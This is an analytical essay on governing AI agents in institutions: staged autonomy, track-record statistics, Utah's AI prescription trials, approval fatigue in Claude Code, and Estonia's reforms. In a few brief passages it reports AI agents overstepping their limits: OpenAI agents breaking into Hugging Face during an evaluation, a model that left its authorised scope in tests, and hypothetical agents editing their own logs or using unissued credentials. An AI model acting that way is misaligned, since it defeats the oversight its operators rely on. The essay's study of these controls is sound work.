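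A company that keeps its old process can also compare the agent with the clerks who did the work before. If it knows that the clerks got 1 per cent of payments wrong, it can check whether the agent does better on the same kind of invoice. If it changed the process at the same time, it could not tell whether the agent or the new process had made the difference.

This evidence is seriously limited because it comes from work that people check, and reviewers who miss errors make the agent look better than it is. The company therefore has to measure how well its reviewers catch errors before it can learn much about its agent. Even good evidence from supervised work doesn't show how the agent would perform with looser control.

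A temporary arrangement may also become permanent without anyone having chosen it. Suppose that approving every payment costs the company $200,000 a year more than a better control would. Replacing the approval step would cost $500,000 now and $150,000 more for each year of delay, as the vendor and the auditors come to rely on it. The company funds only projects that pay for themselves within three years. Today the replacement qualifies, with a payback time of two and a half years. If a busy manager puts it off for a year, the cost rises to $650,000 and the payback time to three and a quarter years. The replacement then no longer qualifies, and each further year of delay adds nine months to the payback time.

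Agents are too new for anyone to know how often this happens. It does no harm if the temporary arrangement turns out to be good, and some arrangements stay easy to replace. But if an arrangement gets harder to replace over time, the company needs to decide early, when it has the least evidence. This partly undermines the claim that adaptation lets reformers wait until they know more.

### Rules written too early

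The argument from lock-in is that a rule written now will reflect today's agents, that agents will soon be different, and that people who have come to depend on the rule will resist changing it. The history of law-following AI supports the first two premises. According to *Law-Following AI*, earlier legal scholars often assumed that a computer could obey a law only if someone first translated the law into code. A legislature that required this translation would have committed developers to a laborious method that language models have since made largely unnecessary.

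A similar mistake is possible today. O'Keefe points out that current agents take instructions in ordinary language, use tools made for people, and mostly work one step at a time. He thinks they may soon communicate in artificial languages and reason without leaving readable text. A statute that relied on auditors reading an agent's written reasoning could then become useless.

O'Keefe draws the opposite conclusion from the same prediction. He argues that as agents become less like people, courts will find it harder to judge them by comparing them to people, and that new laws for agents will probably be necessary. This is the best objection to the argument from lock-in. Rules written for clerks also assume a certain kind of actor, so as agents change, old rules can become obsolete just as new ones can.

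The reply is that keeping the old rules gives a company a fallback. If an agent changes so much that the payment manual no longer suits it, the company can give the invoices back to clerks, who can still follow the manual. But this works only while the company employs enough people who know the job, so a company that dismisses its clerks after a year loses one of the best reasons for having kept their rules.

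The argument from lock-in can also be used to postpone reform indefinitely, because agents will keep changing from year to year. Those who advocate fitting agents to existing institutions "at first" need to explain how to tell when that period has ended.

### Putting an end to "at first"

A review date is the obvious start, but people often renew expiring rules without much thought. The consequence of missing the review matters more. If the arrangement simply continued, the managers who benefit from the agent would have a reason to put the review off. The accounts-payable company could instead decide that its agent loses permission to propose payments on 30 June unless someone has completed a review by then, which would give those managers a reason to get it done. A strict deadline could shut down a useful agent because a reviewer was ill, so the policy might allow one short extension with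 written reasons.

The company should also publish its criteria before it has any results, so that nobody can adjust them to suit the outcome. The criteria should cover whether the old control still works as well as how well the agent performs. The thresholds below are illustrative.

| What the company measures | When it must reconsider the approval step |
|---|---|
| Share of planted errors that reviewers catch | Below 80 per cent for two quarters in a row |
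| Proposals per reviewer per day | Above 120, the most one person can check in six hours at three minutes each |
| Actions that no rule for clerks covers | At the first one, such as negotiating a discount with a supplier's own agent |
| Time for a replacement to pay for itself | Above two and a half years, while the company would still fund it |

Practitioners' proposals mostly lack these elements. CUInsight's stages have no dates and no test for moving from one to the next. Khuperkar comes closer with his "Statement of Business Purpose". Before anyone builds the system, vendor and customer agree on what it is for and how they will judge it over time. But both parties want the agent to succeed, and the statement covers the agent's results, not whether the human checker is still stopping mistakes. An auditor who gains nothing from the agent would be a better judge of that.

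The reviewer also needs the power and the money to act on what she finds. She should be able to extend the arrangement, replace the approval step, or withdraw the agent. If the company sets aside the $500,000 for a replacement when it installs the agent, she won't have to wait for the next budget to replace the old control if she finds it has failed.

Desai and Riedl do not present adaptation as a first stage, so a missed review date could not refute their position. The main new law they imagine is a "safe harbor" statute, which would let a company use rigorous tests to show that it had followed best practice. Advocates of this position would have to state in advance what would count as failure, such as a certain rate of disloyal purchases by agents that had passed the tests.

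## When a track record justifies looser control

A clerk who does well for a year often gets a higher spending limit, and a company may want to treat its payments agent the same way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that organisations relax approval requirements as agents demonstrate reliability, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". This can appeal to both sides of the dispute, because it gives advocates of adaptation a way to decide when to stop relying on the initial controls, and advocates of restructuring a way to change a control without relying on a forecast. However, an agent can also have a good record because reviewers were not checking its work.

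### From supervised work to changed norms

At first, a person has to approve every payment the payments agent proposes before it is made. At this stage, only the department manager has to believe the agent is worth trying. The company then keeps a record of how many payments the agent proposed, how many the reviewers refused or corrected, and which errors were found later. An auditor with no stake in the agent has to accept that the record is complete.

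Senior management next decides whether the record justifies loosening a control, such as by releasing payments under $500 without approval. Norms change last. Other companies copy the arrangement, auditors stop treating the lack of approval as a fault, and a regulator or legislature may rewrite the rule that required approval. Unlike the manager, who has watched the agent work, a legislator knows it only through reports, often from people who profit from it.

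*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, proposes a common format for such evidence. A bank would make a claim that others can test, stating that an agent works reliably at a given level of autonomy, in a given setting, for given kinds of action, and under given controls. The evidence can be the bank's own documents, its own tests, or the same tests run by a qualified independent assessor. The weakest of the claim's four parts sets the overall grade, so thorough testing of the controls cannot make up for an untested claim about autonomy. A supplier or supervisor could then reject a self-reported record that the bank's own managers accept.

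### How many clean cases are enough

If an agent's payments are independent and each fails with probability p, the probability of n payments without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After such a run, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5 per cent. For large n the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 payments without a failure, for example, the failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 per cent.

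The acceptable error rate depends on what errors and reviews cost. If a review costs $4, an error costs $20,000 and reviewers catch every error, removing review saves money only when the agent makes fewer than one error per 5,000 payments. The company needs about 15,000 payments without an error to bring the upper bound on the error rate down to that level.

| Cost of one error | Break-even failure rate for a $4 review | Clean payments needed | Time at 2,000 payments a day |
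|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 1 in 50 | 150 | Less than a day |
| $20,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 15,000 | 7.5 working days |
| $2 million | 1 in 500,000 | 1.5 million | 750 working days, or about three years |

Real reviewers miss errors, but removing them exposes the company only to the errors they would have caught. If they catch only 40 per cent, the added exposure is that 40 per cent, and those are the same errors that show up as refusals during the trial. If reviewers find nothing wrong in 15,000 payments, that is therefore a reason to remove this particular review, whatever its quality, but it doesn't prove that the agent is reliable. The reviewers may have been approving everything without reading it, in which case the company should spend the $4 on a control that works.

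The test can also reject a good agent. An agent that fails once in 10,000 payments fails half as often as the company allows, yet it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 15,000 without a failure. The company can continue the trial after one failure, but the upper bound then becomes about 4.7/n, so it needs roughly 24,000 payments in total. It should set such rules beforehand, because extending the trial until the figures look good makes it more likely to pass an agent that fails too often.

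### Rare and severe failures

The bottom row of the table shows why experience is a poor guide to disasters. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND research report by Kalra and Paddock, works through the same problem for driverless cars. Its standard is the death rate for human drivers, which *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives the distance the cars would have to drive without a death to show they meet the standard, about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

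Showing that the cars are somewhat safer than people takes far more driving than showing that they are about as safe, because the tester has to tell two similar rates apart. Kalra and Paddock estimated that this would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions, which the fleets of the time would have needed tens or hundreds of years to drive. They concluded that test-driving alone could not supply enough evidence, at least for deaths and injuries.

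California loosened its rules with less evidence than that. The state began to license tests with a safety driver in 2014, required companies to report crashes and each time the driver took over, and allowed tests without a driver in 2018. It collected safety data before loosening the rule, as the staged path requires. But test fleets had driven only a small fraction of 275 million miles by then, too few to establish how often the cars would kill someone. At most, the data showed how often less serious problems occurred.

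Minor failures can be a warning of major ones if both have the same causes. For the payments agent, the company could count the times its software blocked an attempt to exceed a limit. But an agent that handles invoices very accurately may still, once, do something drastic that has nothing to do with invoices. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, a kind of event that no count of routine errors would have measured.

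A company can reduce the track record it needs by limiting how much money an error can lose. If software outside the agent caps the loss from any one error at $20,000 instead of $2 million, the company needs 15,000 clean payments instead of 1.5 million. Installing a cap takes far less time than collecting three years of evidence, but it helps only with losses that the software can measure.

### When the count misleads

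The figure of 15,000 is right only if each payment is a separate test of the agent, which is often not the case. Suppose the invoices come in groups of 50 so similar that the agent gets each group either all right or all wrong. The company then has only 300 tests, and the upper bound is 1 per cent, fifty times higher than if every payment counted separately. Hsu and colleagues describe a related problem at banks where staff build many agents on one shared platform. A faulty tool or an overly broad credential appears in every agent, so clean records from a hundred of them provide much less than a hundred times the evidence of one.

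Conditions also have to stay the same. At 2,000 payments a day, the company would finish its trial in a week and a half, without having seen a year-end, a new tax rule or a supplier's bankruptcy. Spreading the sample over a year would help. Changes caused by the looser control itself are harder to deal with. Once suppliers learn that nobody reads small invoices, a dishonest supplier has a reason to send false ones, and the record from the supervised period contains no such attempts.

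For this reason, a company should not go straight from reviewing everything to reviewing nothing. It could release a random 5 per cent of payments without prior approval and check all of them afterwards. This would produce evidence about work done under the new conditions while limiting any damage. The company should not announce which payments these are.

Undetected failures are the most serious threat to a track record because they look like successes. A duplicate payment may come to light when the supplier returns the money, but an overpayment that the supplier keeps may never be discovered. The company can estimate how many errors it misses by planting some, or by having someone recheck a random sample in detail. Without such an estimate, it knows only that nobody complained about the 15,000 payments.

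### Whether a record survives a model update

An agent's track record can become outdated overnight in a way a clerk's can't, because the vendor can replace the agent's model. Hsu and colleagues would attach the record to a particular deployment, including its model version, surrounding software, tools and credentials. Each deployment's profile would have an expiry date and a list of changes that cancel it. These would ordinarily include a change of model or surrounding software that could alter tested behaviour, a move to a more consequential kind of action, and the removal of an important control.

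A recent decision by OpenAI supports this caution. The company began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Later that month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that it had shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A company that lets an agent release payments alone relies on it to stay within scope. Even months of good results from GPT-6 Astra would have given a customer no grounds to expect trouble from GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI caught the problem before release by testing the new model, not from the earlier model's record. The case does not show how the two models compared on the same tests.

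But starting from zero after every update would be wasteful. The company can run the old and new versions on the same 15,000 past payments and have people examine only those where the two disagree. If there are 150 of these, the work takes a day or two. This preserves much of the old record for an agent that matches invoices, but it works less well for one that negotiates with suppliers, because a replay can't show how suppliers would respond to anything the new version does differently.

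How much this matters depends on payment volume. An agent that makes 2,000 payments a day can build a new record in under two weeks, well before the next monthly update. At 50 payments a day, it needs 300 working days, and the vendor may replace the model several times before then. A company with so few payments can almost never justify looser control by counting clean cases, so it has to rely on caps, tests and review of the riskiest payments.

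### Utah's prescription trial

Utah has written staged autonomy into an agreement with the company Doctronic. Since January 2026, Doctronic's AI system has processed renewals of about 190 medicines that a licensed clinician has already prescribed. The state permits this through a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which a regulator suspends or relaxes specific rules for a limited time. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a patient chooses the medicine from a list, answers a few questions and pays $4.

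Published accounts differ on when doctors can stop reviewing renewals before they go out. Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company, and *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an article in JAMA Health Forum, say that doctors review the first 250 patients. Fortune (2026), Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, and Nonalgorithmic say that they review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. The second version is more likely. In August, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* described the trial as still in its first phase, with doctors in the loop. Patients had made 2,317 requests by the end of September, so the trial would probably have passed 250 patients long before August. In the next phase, according to Nonalgorithmic, doctors check 1,000 more requests after the prescriptions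 have gone out.

By the 3/n rule, 250 clean renewals are consistent with a failure rate as high as 1.2 per cent. If all 1,250 were clean, the upper bound would fall to 0.24 per cent. That may be enough for a medicine that rarely does harm if a patient takes it for another month, but it is weak evidence for one drug on the list, a heart failure medicine that is safe only with regular blood tests.

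Doctronic's own doctors have also disagreed with some of the system's decisions on renewals, according to results for the first five months reported by Fierce Healthcare. The system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the first doctor agreed with 91 per cent of these recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case, and in 97 per cent of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. Counting approval by either doctor can only raise the figure. The system referred the remaining 28 per cent of requests to doctors, who thought it had been too cautious in 31 per cent of them.

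The Utah Investigative Journalism Project and the radio station KUER published later figures in an October report, which Nonalgorithmic summarises. The AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests. Among the renewals that doctors reviewed, 13 raised safety concerns on which both doctors disagreed with the AI. That would be a rate of 1 in 178 even if doctors had reviewed all 2,317 requests, and more than 1 in 50 if the right comparison is with the completed renewals.

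Doctronic reports no adverse events, but it is unclear who would have noticed one. If a renewed drug damages a patient's kidneys, the patient may see a different doctor about it months later. The reviewers judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they would not have seen a blood test that the AI didn't have. Nonalgorithmic cites researchers in JAMA Internal Medicine who found no public evidence that the system has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes, and who point out that its rules cannot escalate a case based on data it lacks.

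The trial also raises the question of whether the record comes from the same agent doing the same task. Before it began, Doctronic told the state that its AI had matched doctors in 99.2 per cent of cases, but according to Becker's Hospital Review these were 500 urgent care cases, not renewals. One of its founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more medicines where it had been overcautious. This would be a sensible use of the results, but the tuned system would approve renewals that the old one had referred to a doctor, and the earlier record doesn't measure how well it does on those. Fortune reports that the founders also hope to move on to new prescriptions, such as antibiotics, where the AI would have to decide whether someone needs a drug at all, which is a different task from renewing one.

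Utah has had the most difficulty with the question of who had to accept the evidence. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reports that a board of five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversaw the programme. The head of the state's medical licensing board said he and his colleagues learned of the programme from the news, and 11 members of the licensing board wrote to ask for a halt. Their support matters even if the law doesn't require it, because doctors and pharmacists have to work with the results. The state has since formed a joint working group with the licensing board and begun an independent review, although Nonalgorithmic notes that the reviewers are ten volunteer clinicians, not an official auditor.

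The state's newer trials correct some of this. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes one by Nolla Health, whose AI has written new prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels since 5 October. A doctor reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients beforehand and for the next 400 afterwards, then at least 10 per cent each month. Nolla met the licensing board before the state approved its trial, and a doctor chosen by the board oversees the reviews. The shorter trial period fits the break-even calculation, since the likely harm is dry or peeling skin. Two other companies, August AI and Expect Fitness, need regulators' written approval before they reduce human oversight. Requiring approval is better than a threshold based only on the number of cases, because someone has to read the results before the next stage begins.

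KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) adds that the state has brought in outside evaluators and two large health systems. Still, Utah let an AI write new prescriptions before the review of its first trial was finished. Doctronic's record cannot justify that decision, though the low risk of acne creams may.

### Earned trust or habit

People also loosen control without deciding to. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which at the time asked by default before each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions.

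Anthropic interprets this as people gradually coming to trust the agent and changing strategy, from approving every step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the figures also fit other explanations. People who reach 750 sessions liked the agent enough to continue, and they may have trusted it more from the start. Someone who approves each step also has less need to interrupt. The most common reason for interrupting, in 32 per cent of cases, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, so a higher rate of interruption is weak evidence that people were watching for danger.

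Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) points more towards habit. It reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission requests. By itself this proves little, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

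Fifty harmless requests are weak evidence of safety, since by the 3/n rule they are compatible with 6 per cent of requests being dangerous. Even an excellent record would only justify checking less often. It would not excuse these approvals, because the dangerous command was on the screen in front of the person who approved it. The decline during a session therefore looks like habit rather than earned trust.

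The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people at work may do better. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it published when it replaced most of these requests with an automated check. That check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. If the comparison holds up, it is a good argument for replacing a weak control with a stronger one, whether or not the agent has a track record.

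A company that sees its own reviewers approving faster can look for evidence that separates the two explanations.

| Evidence | If the agent has earned trust | If approval has become a habit |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Reviewers still catch most of those they look at | They catch fewer as the number of approvals grows |
| Time per approval | They spend longer on large or unusual payments | They spend the same few seconds on everything |
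| A model update or a run of errors | They slow down and refuse more | Nothing changes |
| A detailed recheck of approved payments | It finds few errors | It may find many, or nobody has done one |

Changes after an update are especially informative, because trust based on evidence should fall when the evidence gets worse. A company needs evidence about both the agent (the last row) and its reviewers (the other rows). Reviewers who have stopped paying attention may still give freedom to an agent that deserves it, but only by luck.

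Hsu and colleagues would classify an agent by what its reviewers do, measured by approval times, edits, refusals and whether they catch planted errors. If the logs show that reviewers approve reflexively, the agent would count as working largely on its own, even though the software still asks for approval. A company could not use a year of such approvals to argue for more autonomy, because the year would count as unsupervised work that somebody still has to check.

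### Taking autonomy back

A company that loosens a control after good results should also tighten it after bad ones, and it has to decide how before anything goes wrong. Restoring full review after any failure would be too strict. At 2,000 payments a day, an agent that fails once in 10,000 payments will fail about once a week, even though its failure rate is half the break-even rate.

A better trigger counts failures over a period. Suppose the company restores review after six failures in 20,000 payments, which is two working weeks' volume. The agent that fails once in 10,000 payments would reach six by chance in about 2 per cent of such periods, or roughly once every two and a half years. If an update made it five times worse, there would be a 93 per cent chance of restoring review within the first two weeks. This depends on finding the failures within those two weeks, so the company has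 to keep checking a sample after it stops reviewing everything.

Some failures should count the first time they happen. If the agent edits its own log or uses a credential that nobody gave it, its accuracy with invoices is irrelevant. Hsu and colleagues similarly propose minimum conditions that an agent must meet regardless of its average performance, and their profile of an agent stops being valid as soon as the agent operates outside its stated boundary. Where many agents share a platform, a breach of the platform's limits would cancel all their profiles.

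Regulators can withdraw only some of the permissions they have granted. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit and dragged the pedestrian. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver, saying among other things that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, so the suspension moved it back a stage. Utah instead narrowed the range of tasks. HealthDay reports that after the licensing board protested, the state continued Doctronic's trial but removed two drugs from the list.

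Returning to an earlier control helps only if that control still works. Anthropic says that when the automated check in Claude Code blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. In the company's experiment, testers who were asked in this way caught 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands. Users may well be more alert just after a series of blocked actions, but the experiment did not test this.

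The payments company would be short of reviewers when it restored review. Reviewing 2,000 payments a day properly takes 17 people, and after a year of looser control the company might have only two left who know the work. Together they could check 240 payments a day, so the company would have to slow the agent to that rate and decide in advance which suppliers would wait for their money. If the agent kept running at full speed, the two reviewers, each checking for six hours a day, would have about 22 seconds for each payment.

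## The case for restructuring institutions

When a company can no longer staff its old approval step, its controls have changed, even if nobody decided to change them. Advocates of restructuring want organisations to make such changes deliberately and early, for three separate reasons. They argue that existing procedures keep agents from being as useful as they could be, that the same procedures fail to stop agents from doing harm, and that these procedures already served people badly before agents arrived.

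These arguments support different reforms, which can conflict. For example, a manager worried about waste may remove an approval step that one worried about control would strengthen.

| Argument | What has to be true | Reform it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Waste | Approvals, and not some other step, hold up the work | Remove, move or combine approvals |
| Control | Agents can do harm that existing approvals and audits miss | Add monitoring, identities and limits designed for agents |
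| Poor service | Procedures defeat their own purpose even when only people follow them | Give officials more skill and discretion, with or without agents |

### More code, few more releases

Some of the best figures on waste come from software development. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Most of the increase is therefore lost between writing code and releasing it.

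A gap of this size can appear even if no approval is wasteful, though slow approvals could be the reason. Suppose a release used to take 100 days of consecutive steps, including 36 days of writing code. If programmers now write code 2.8 times as fast, that step takes 13 days and the others still take 64. A release then takes 77 days, so the team can publish 30 per cent more releases a year. The 64 days may include approvals, but they also include deciding what to build, testing it and writing instructions for users.

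The amount the team could gain by reforming its approvals depends on how many of those 64 days they take. If approvals take 20 days and the team abolishes them, it can publish 76 per cent more releases than it did originally. If they take five days, the increase is only 39 per cent. A company can measure this by recording how long each change waits and for whom, which is much cheaper than redesigning the process.

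The gap may also have causes other than a bottleneck. AI makes it easy to write code that nobody needs, so activity may have become a worse measure of useful work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found no matching rise in downloads, which suggests that even the additional releases gave users little that they wanted, and faster approvals would not change that. Human review also did not hold back the company that He and colleagues studied, because people there reviewed a smaller share of the changes. The software figures are therefore a good reason to look for a bottleneck, but weak evidence that approvals are causing it.

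### Electric motors and re-engineering

History offers some support for redesigning work around a new technology. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, describes how American factories adopted electricity. A steam-powered factory ran its machines from a central engine through shafts and belts, so the machines had to stand where the shafts could reach them. Many owners first used electric motors to turn the same shafts. They gained much more once each machine had its own motor, because they could then arrange machines in the order of the work and build cheaper, single-storey factories.

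Power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. They took roughly two more decades to reach half, and factory productivity grew rapidly only in the 1920s.

An AI agent that fills in a clerk's old approval form is like an electric motor attached to the drive shaft of a steam-era factory. The comparison makes it plausible that the largest gains require a new process, but it doesn't show that companies should hurry. Factory owners delayed redesigning their plants partly because the old buildings still worked and were expensive to replace. A company might likewise do best to redesign its payment process when it next has to replace its accounting system.

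Unlike a shaft, which only carried power, an approval may protect someone. If an owner removed a shaft that he needed, the machines stopped, but a company that removes such an approval may not discover for years that fraud has increased. David himself cautioned against taking the analogy between computers and electricity too literally.

Michael Hammer's article *Reengineering Work: Don't Automate, Obliterate* appeared in the same year. Hammer, a management consultant, told companies to stop using computers to speed up old processes and to design new ones. Besides Ford's accounts-payable department, he described the insurer Mutual Benefit Life. An application there went through as many as 30 steps, five departments and 19 people, and typically took five to 25 days. The company gave each application to one case manager, supported by software, and applications then took two to five days on average.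 Hammer also advised companies to let the people who do the work make the decisions, and to build controls into the process. Advocates of agents now give similar advice.

Many companies that followed Hammer were disappointed. In *Reengineering the Corporation* (1993), he and James Champy estimated that 50 to 70 per cent of attempts did not achieve the dramatic results intended, though they called the estimate unscientific. In *The Fad That Forgot People* (1995), Thomas Davenport, another early advocate, cited a survey of 99 completed projects that rated the results of 67 per cent as mediocre, marginal or failed. Davenport blamed managers who had ignored their employees and used re-engineering as a name for layoffs.

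Neither figure shows how similar companies did without re-engineering, and a project can miss an ambitious target and still be worth its cost. But both figures suggest that Ford's success was unusual. Mutual Benefit Life also shows that a faster process may be weak evidence of an institution's health. Regulators seized the insurer in 1991 after losses on property investments, which were unrelated to how it handled applications.

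### The cascade of rigidity

One argument for restructuring institutions is that they already serve people poorly. This argument does not depend on what agents can do. Pahlka, a former US deputy chief technology officer, argues that each office in a hierarchy makes the guidance from above more specific and prescriptive, until the people who do the work have no room for judgement. She calls this the "cascade of rigidity".

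Pahlka's main example is the Federal Information Security Management Act (FISMA), which gives government software teams about 300 security controls to choose from. A competent team should choose the controls that suit its system and focus on implementing and testing them. But she says teams routinely have to implement all 300 before they can launch anything.

This can happen when everyone reads the law correctly. Even a simple website needs signatures from officials at several levels, most of whom lack the technical knowledge to judge which controls matter. If attackers later break in, an official who accepted less than the full list of controls looks more careless than one who insisted on it. Compliance officers have the same incentive, and a single refusal to sign can bring back the full list. The extra work can add months or years, and it takes time from testing, which would do more for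 security.

Changing the wording of the law may help less than reducing the number of officials who must agree. Suppose seven officials must accept a team's shorter list, and each independently does so 90 per cent of the time. All seven will accept it only 48 per cent of the time (0.9⁷). If Congress rewrites the law so that each official is half as likely to refuse, the figure rises to 70 per cent (0.95⁷). If the law stays the same but only two officials must agree, it rises to 81 per cent (0.9²).

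Federal hiring follows the same pattern. In 2017 the Defense Digital Service, a technology team in the Pentagon, held a contest to find security flaws, and Jack Cable beat 600 other researchers. The team encouraged him to apply for a job, but a personnel officer saw no connection between the programming tools on his résumé and the official job description. The personnel office advised him to sell computers at an electronics shop for a few years and then reapply. Many officials wrongly believe the law forbids technical experts to assess candidates at this stage.

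Pahlka concludes that governments pay too much attention to how strict rules should be and too little to whether officials can use a technology well. She compares this to obsessing over car safety features without teaching anyone to drive. She wants agencies to employ more people who understand both the technology and the service, and legislators to ask agencies which constraints prevent good work. For example, one agency had almost no flexibility in its spending, so she suggested a fund it could spend on needs as they arose.

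She supports this by comparing two federal projects, neither of which used AI as far as she knows. The tax authority built a filing tool with an internal team, and 90 per cent of surveyed users rated it excellent or above average. The Department of Education relied on conventional contracts for a new student aid form, and lost track of 70,000 emails containing applicants' documents. The comparison is suggestive, but she chose both cases, and the tax tool was a pilot for a limited group. For security controls, she relies on testimony from people who work in government technology and does not count how many projects had to implement the full list.

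Some of the rigidity exists for a reason. Pahlka notes that the civil service rules began as a defence against officials who gave jobs to their friends. Officials with more discretion can misuse it, so an agency that removes a rule needs another way to detect favouritism.

Her argument supports a reform other than a new statute on agents, because she considers FISMA a fine law as written and a new statute would pass through the same hierarchy. Even within a company, a rule that someone must review "unusual" payments could come to cover every payment, because no manager wants to be responsible for exempting one. Agents could also hide the problem by completing the paperwork for 300 controls in an afternoon, which would end the delay but leave the same badly chosen controls in place.

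### The Agentic State

Ilves and colleagues argue for restructuring on the grounds of both poor service and waste. Their May 2025 paper divides government into ten "layers", from public services to procurement, and describes how agents could change each one. Changes to the workflow, compliance and procurement layers would affect controls most directly.

Officials would set a measurable result for each workflow and let agents choose the steps. One proposed target is to process routine benefit claims with more than 97 per cent accuracy and explain each decision in plain language. For an agency that decides a million claims a year, that target allows almost 30,000 wrong decisions. Human officials may make more mistakes than that, so the agency would first need to measure their error rate. It would also need to know how many of the errors deny money to people entitled to it. Speed targets have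 a similar weakness. A planning office that must approve 90 per cent of permits within ten days can meet that target by leaving the most difficult tenth until last.

Agents inside companies would continuously monitor data for compliance, replacing periodic inspections and reports. An agent could answer a regulator's questions with just "yes" or "no", so the company would not have to hand over confidential records. Ilves and colleagues hope that regulators could then relax rules that have a wide safety margin to allow for imperfect compliance. They put the cost of compliance and reporting in the European Union at up to 3.5 per cent of GDP, though their source dates from 2006.

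If an agent checks a company's compliance and gives the regulator only a "yes", the regulator has to trust the agent's judgement. Ilves and colleagues would require software that outsiders can verify and the company cannot secretly alter. Verification would show that the right program ran, but not that it interpreted the rules correctly. The regulator would still have to test the program on companies that inspectors had checked for compliance in detail.

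In procurement, governments would buy results instead of software or hours of work. A vendor might earn a fee for each compliant permit, with a bonus for few errors. Ilves and colleagues estimate that if half of routine decisions and frontline work moved to such contracts, the share of public spending open to procurement could rise from one-third to well over half. But vendors would earn more by approving doubtful permit applications or, if paid per violation, by reporting violations that did not occur. The paper's open questions include perverse incentives and how to avoid dependence on a single provider.

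The second version, from October 2025, has twelve layers and more than 20 contributors, including Pahlka. Ilves and colleagues now treat the governance of agents, cybersecurity and public finance as separate layers. They urge governments to start with deployments of limited scope, which is sensible because the programme is mainly a vision of what governments could do. In the May paper, they left AI safety and regulation for later and acknowledged that even the most digitally advanced administrations were only beginning to experiment.

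### What Estonia has done

Estonia, where Ilves was the government's chief information officer, is trying to write such ideas into law. The country wants people to use many essential state services mainly through AI, according to Defense One (2025). The Estonian Information System Authority is preparing a service that would let companies' software interact with government systems directly and in real time. Estonia's parliament, the Riigikogu, passed a supplementary budget for 2026 that gives €10.98 million to the national AI programme, including training and projects to make the public sector more efficient.

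Two legal reforms matter more for the dispute over institutions. Estonian computers already calculate tax refunds and grant child benefits, although no law explicitly permits this. In December 2025 the Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs proposed to permit it, and to let software make some decisions that require discretion, such as the size of a penalty for late tax. According to ERR News' *Estonia mulling automating late fees and other penalties*, the software would follow programmed rules about, for example, the length of the delay and whether the person had been late before. The person would have about 10 to 14 days to object, and an official would take over if they did.

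*PÕSK protokoll nr 171* (2026), the official minutes of a Riigikogu committee, lists preparation for the bill's second reading on 4 June 2026. One submission on the draft, *Arvamus Haldusmenetluse seaduse muutmise seaduse eelnoule*, objects that the text does not distinguish by type of decision or amount of discretion. An agency could therefore automate any decision it had the power to make, even one that depended on an abstract legal standard. The ministry says it has simpler cases in mind, but that intention would not bind agencies as a statute would.

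The other reform concerns agents that act for private individuals. In June 2026 Prime Minister Kristen Michal announced that Estonia would be the first country to give agents official digital identities. ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026) reports that a user could then limit an agent to viewing data, for example, or to making payments up to a fixed amount, without giving it access to everything.

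By October the government had reduced the plan to one registered agent per person, with none for companies. ERR News' *Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous* describes 11 pages of criticism from Cybernetica, a company that helped build Estonia's digital government. Cybernetica's main technical point was that a code in a register is of little use unless the agent can prove its identity as securely as a person with an Estonian ID card. No ministry had approved the bill by the deadline. UA.News' *Estonia criticizes bill on registering AI agents* adds that the national IT association wanted clearer rules on liability, and that the government still planned to send the bill to parliament in early November.

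Estonia has thus begun to restructure its laws, but its plans are no evidence yet that agents work better under new ones.

### Permits issued within seconds

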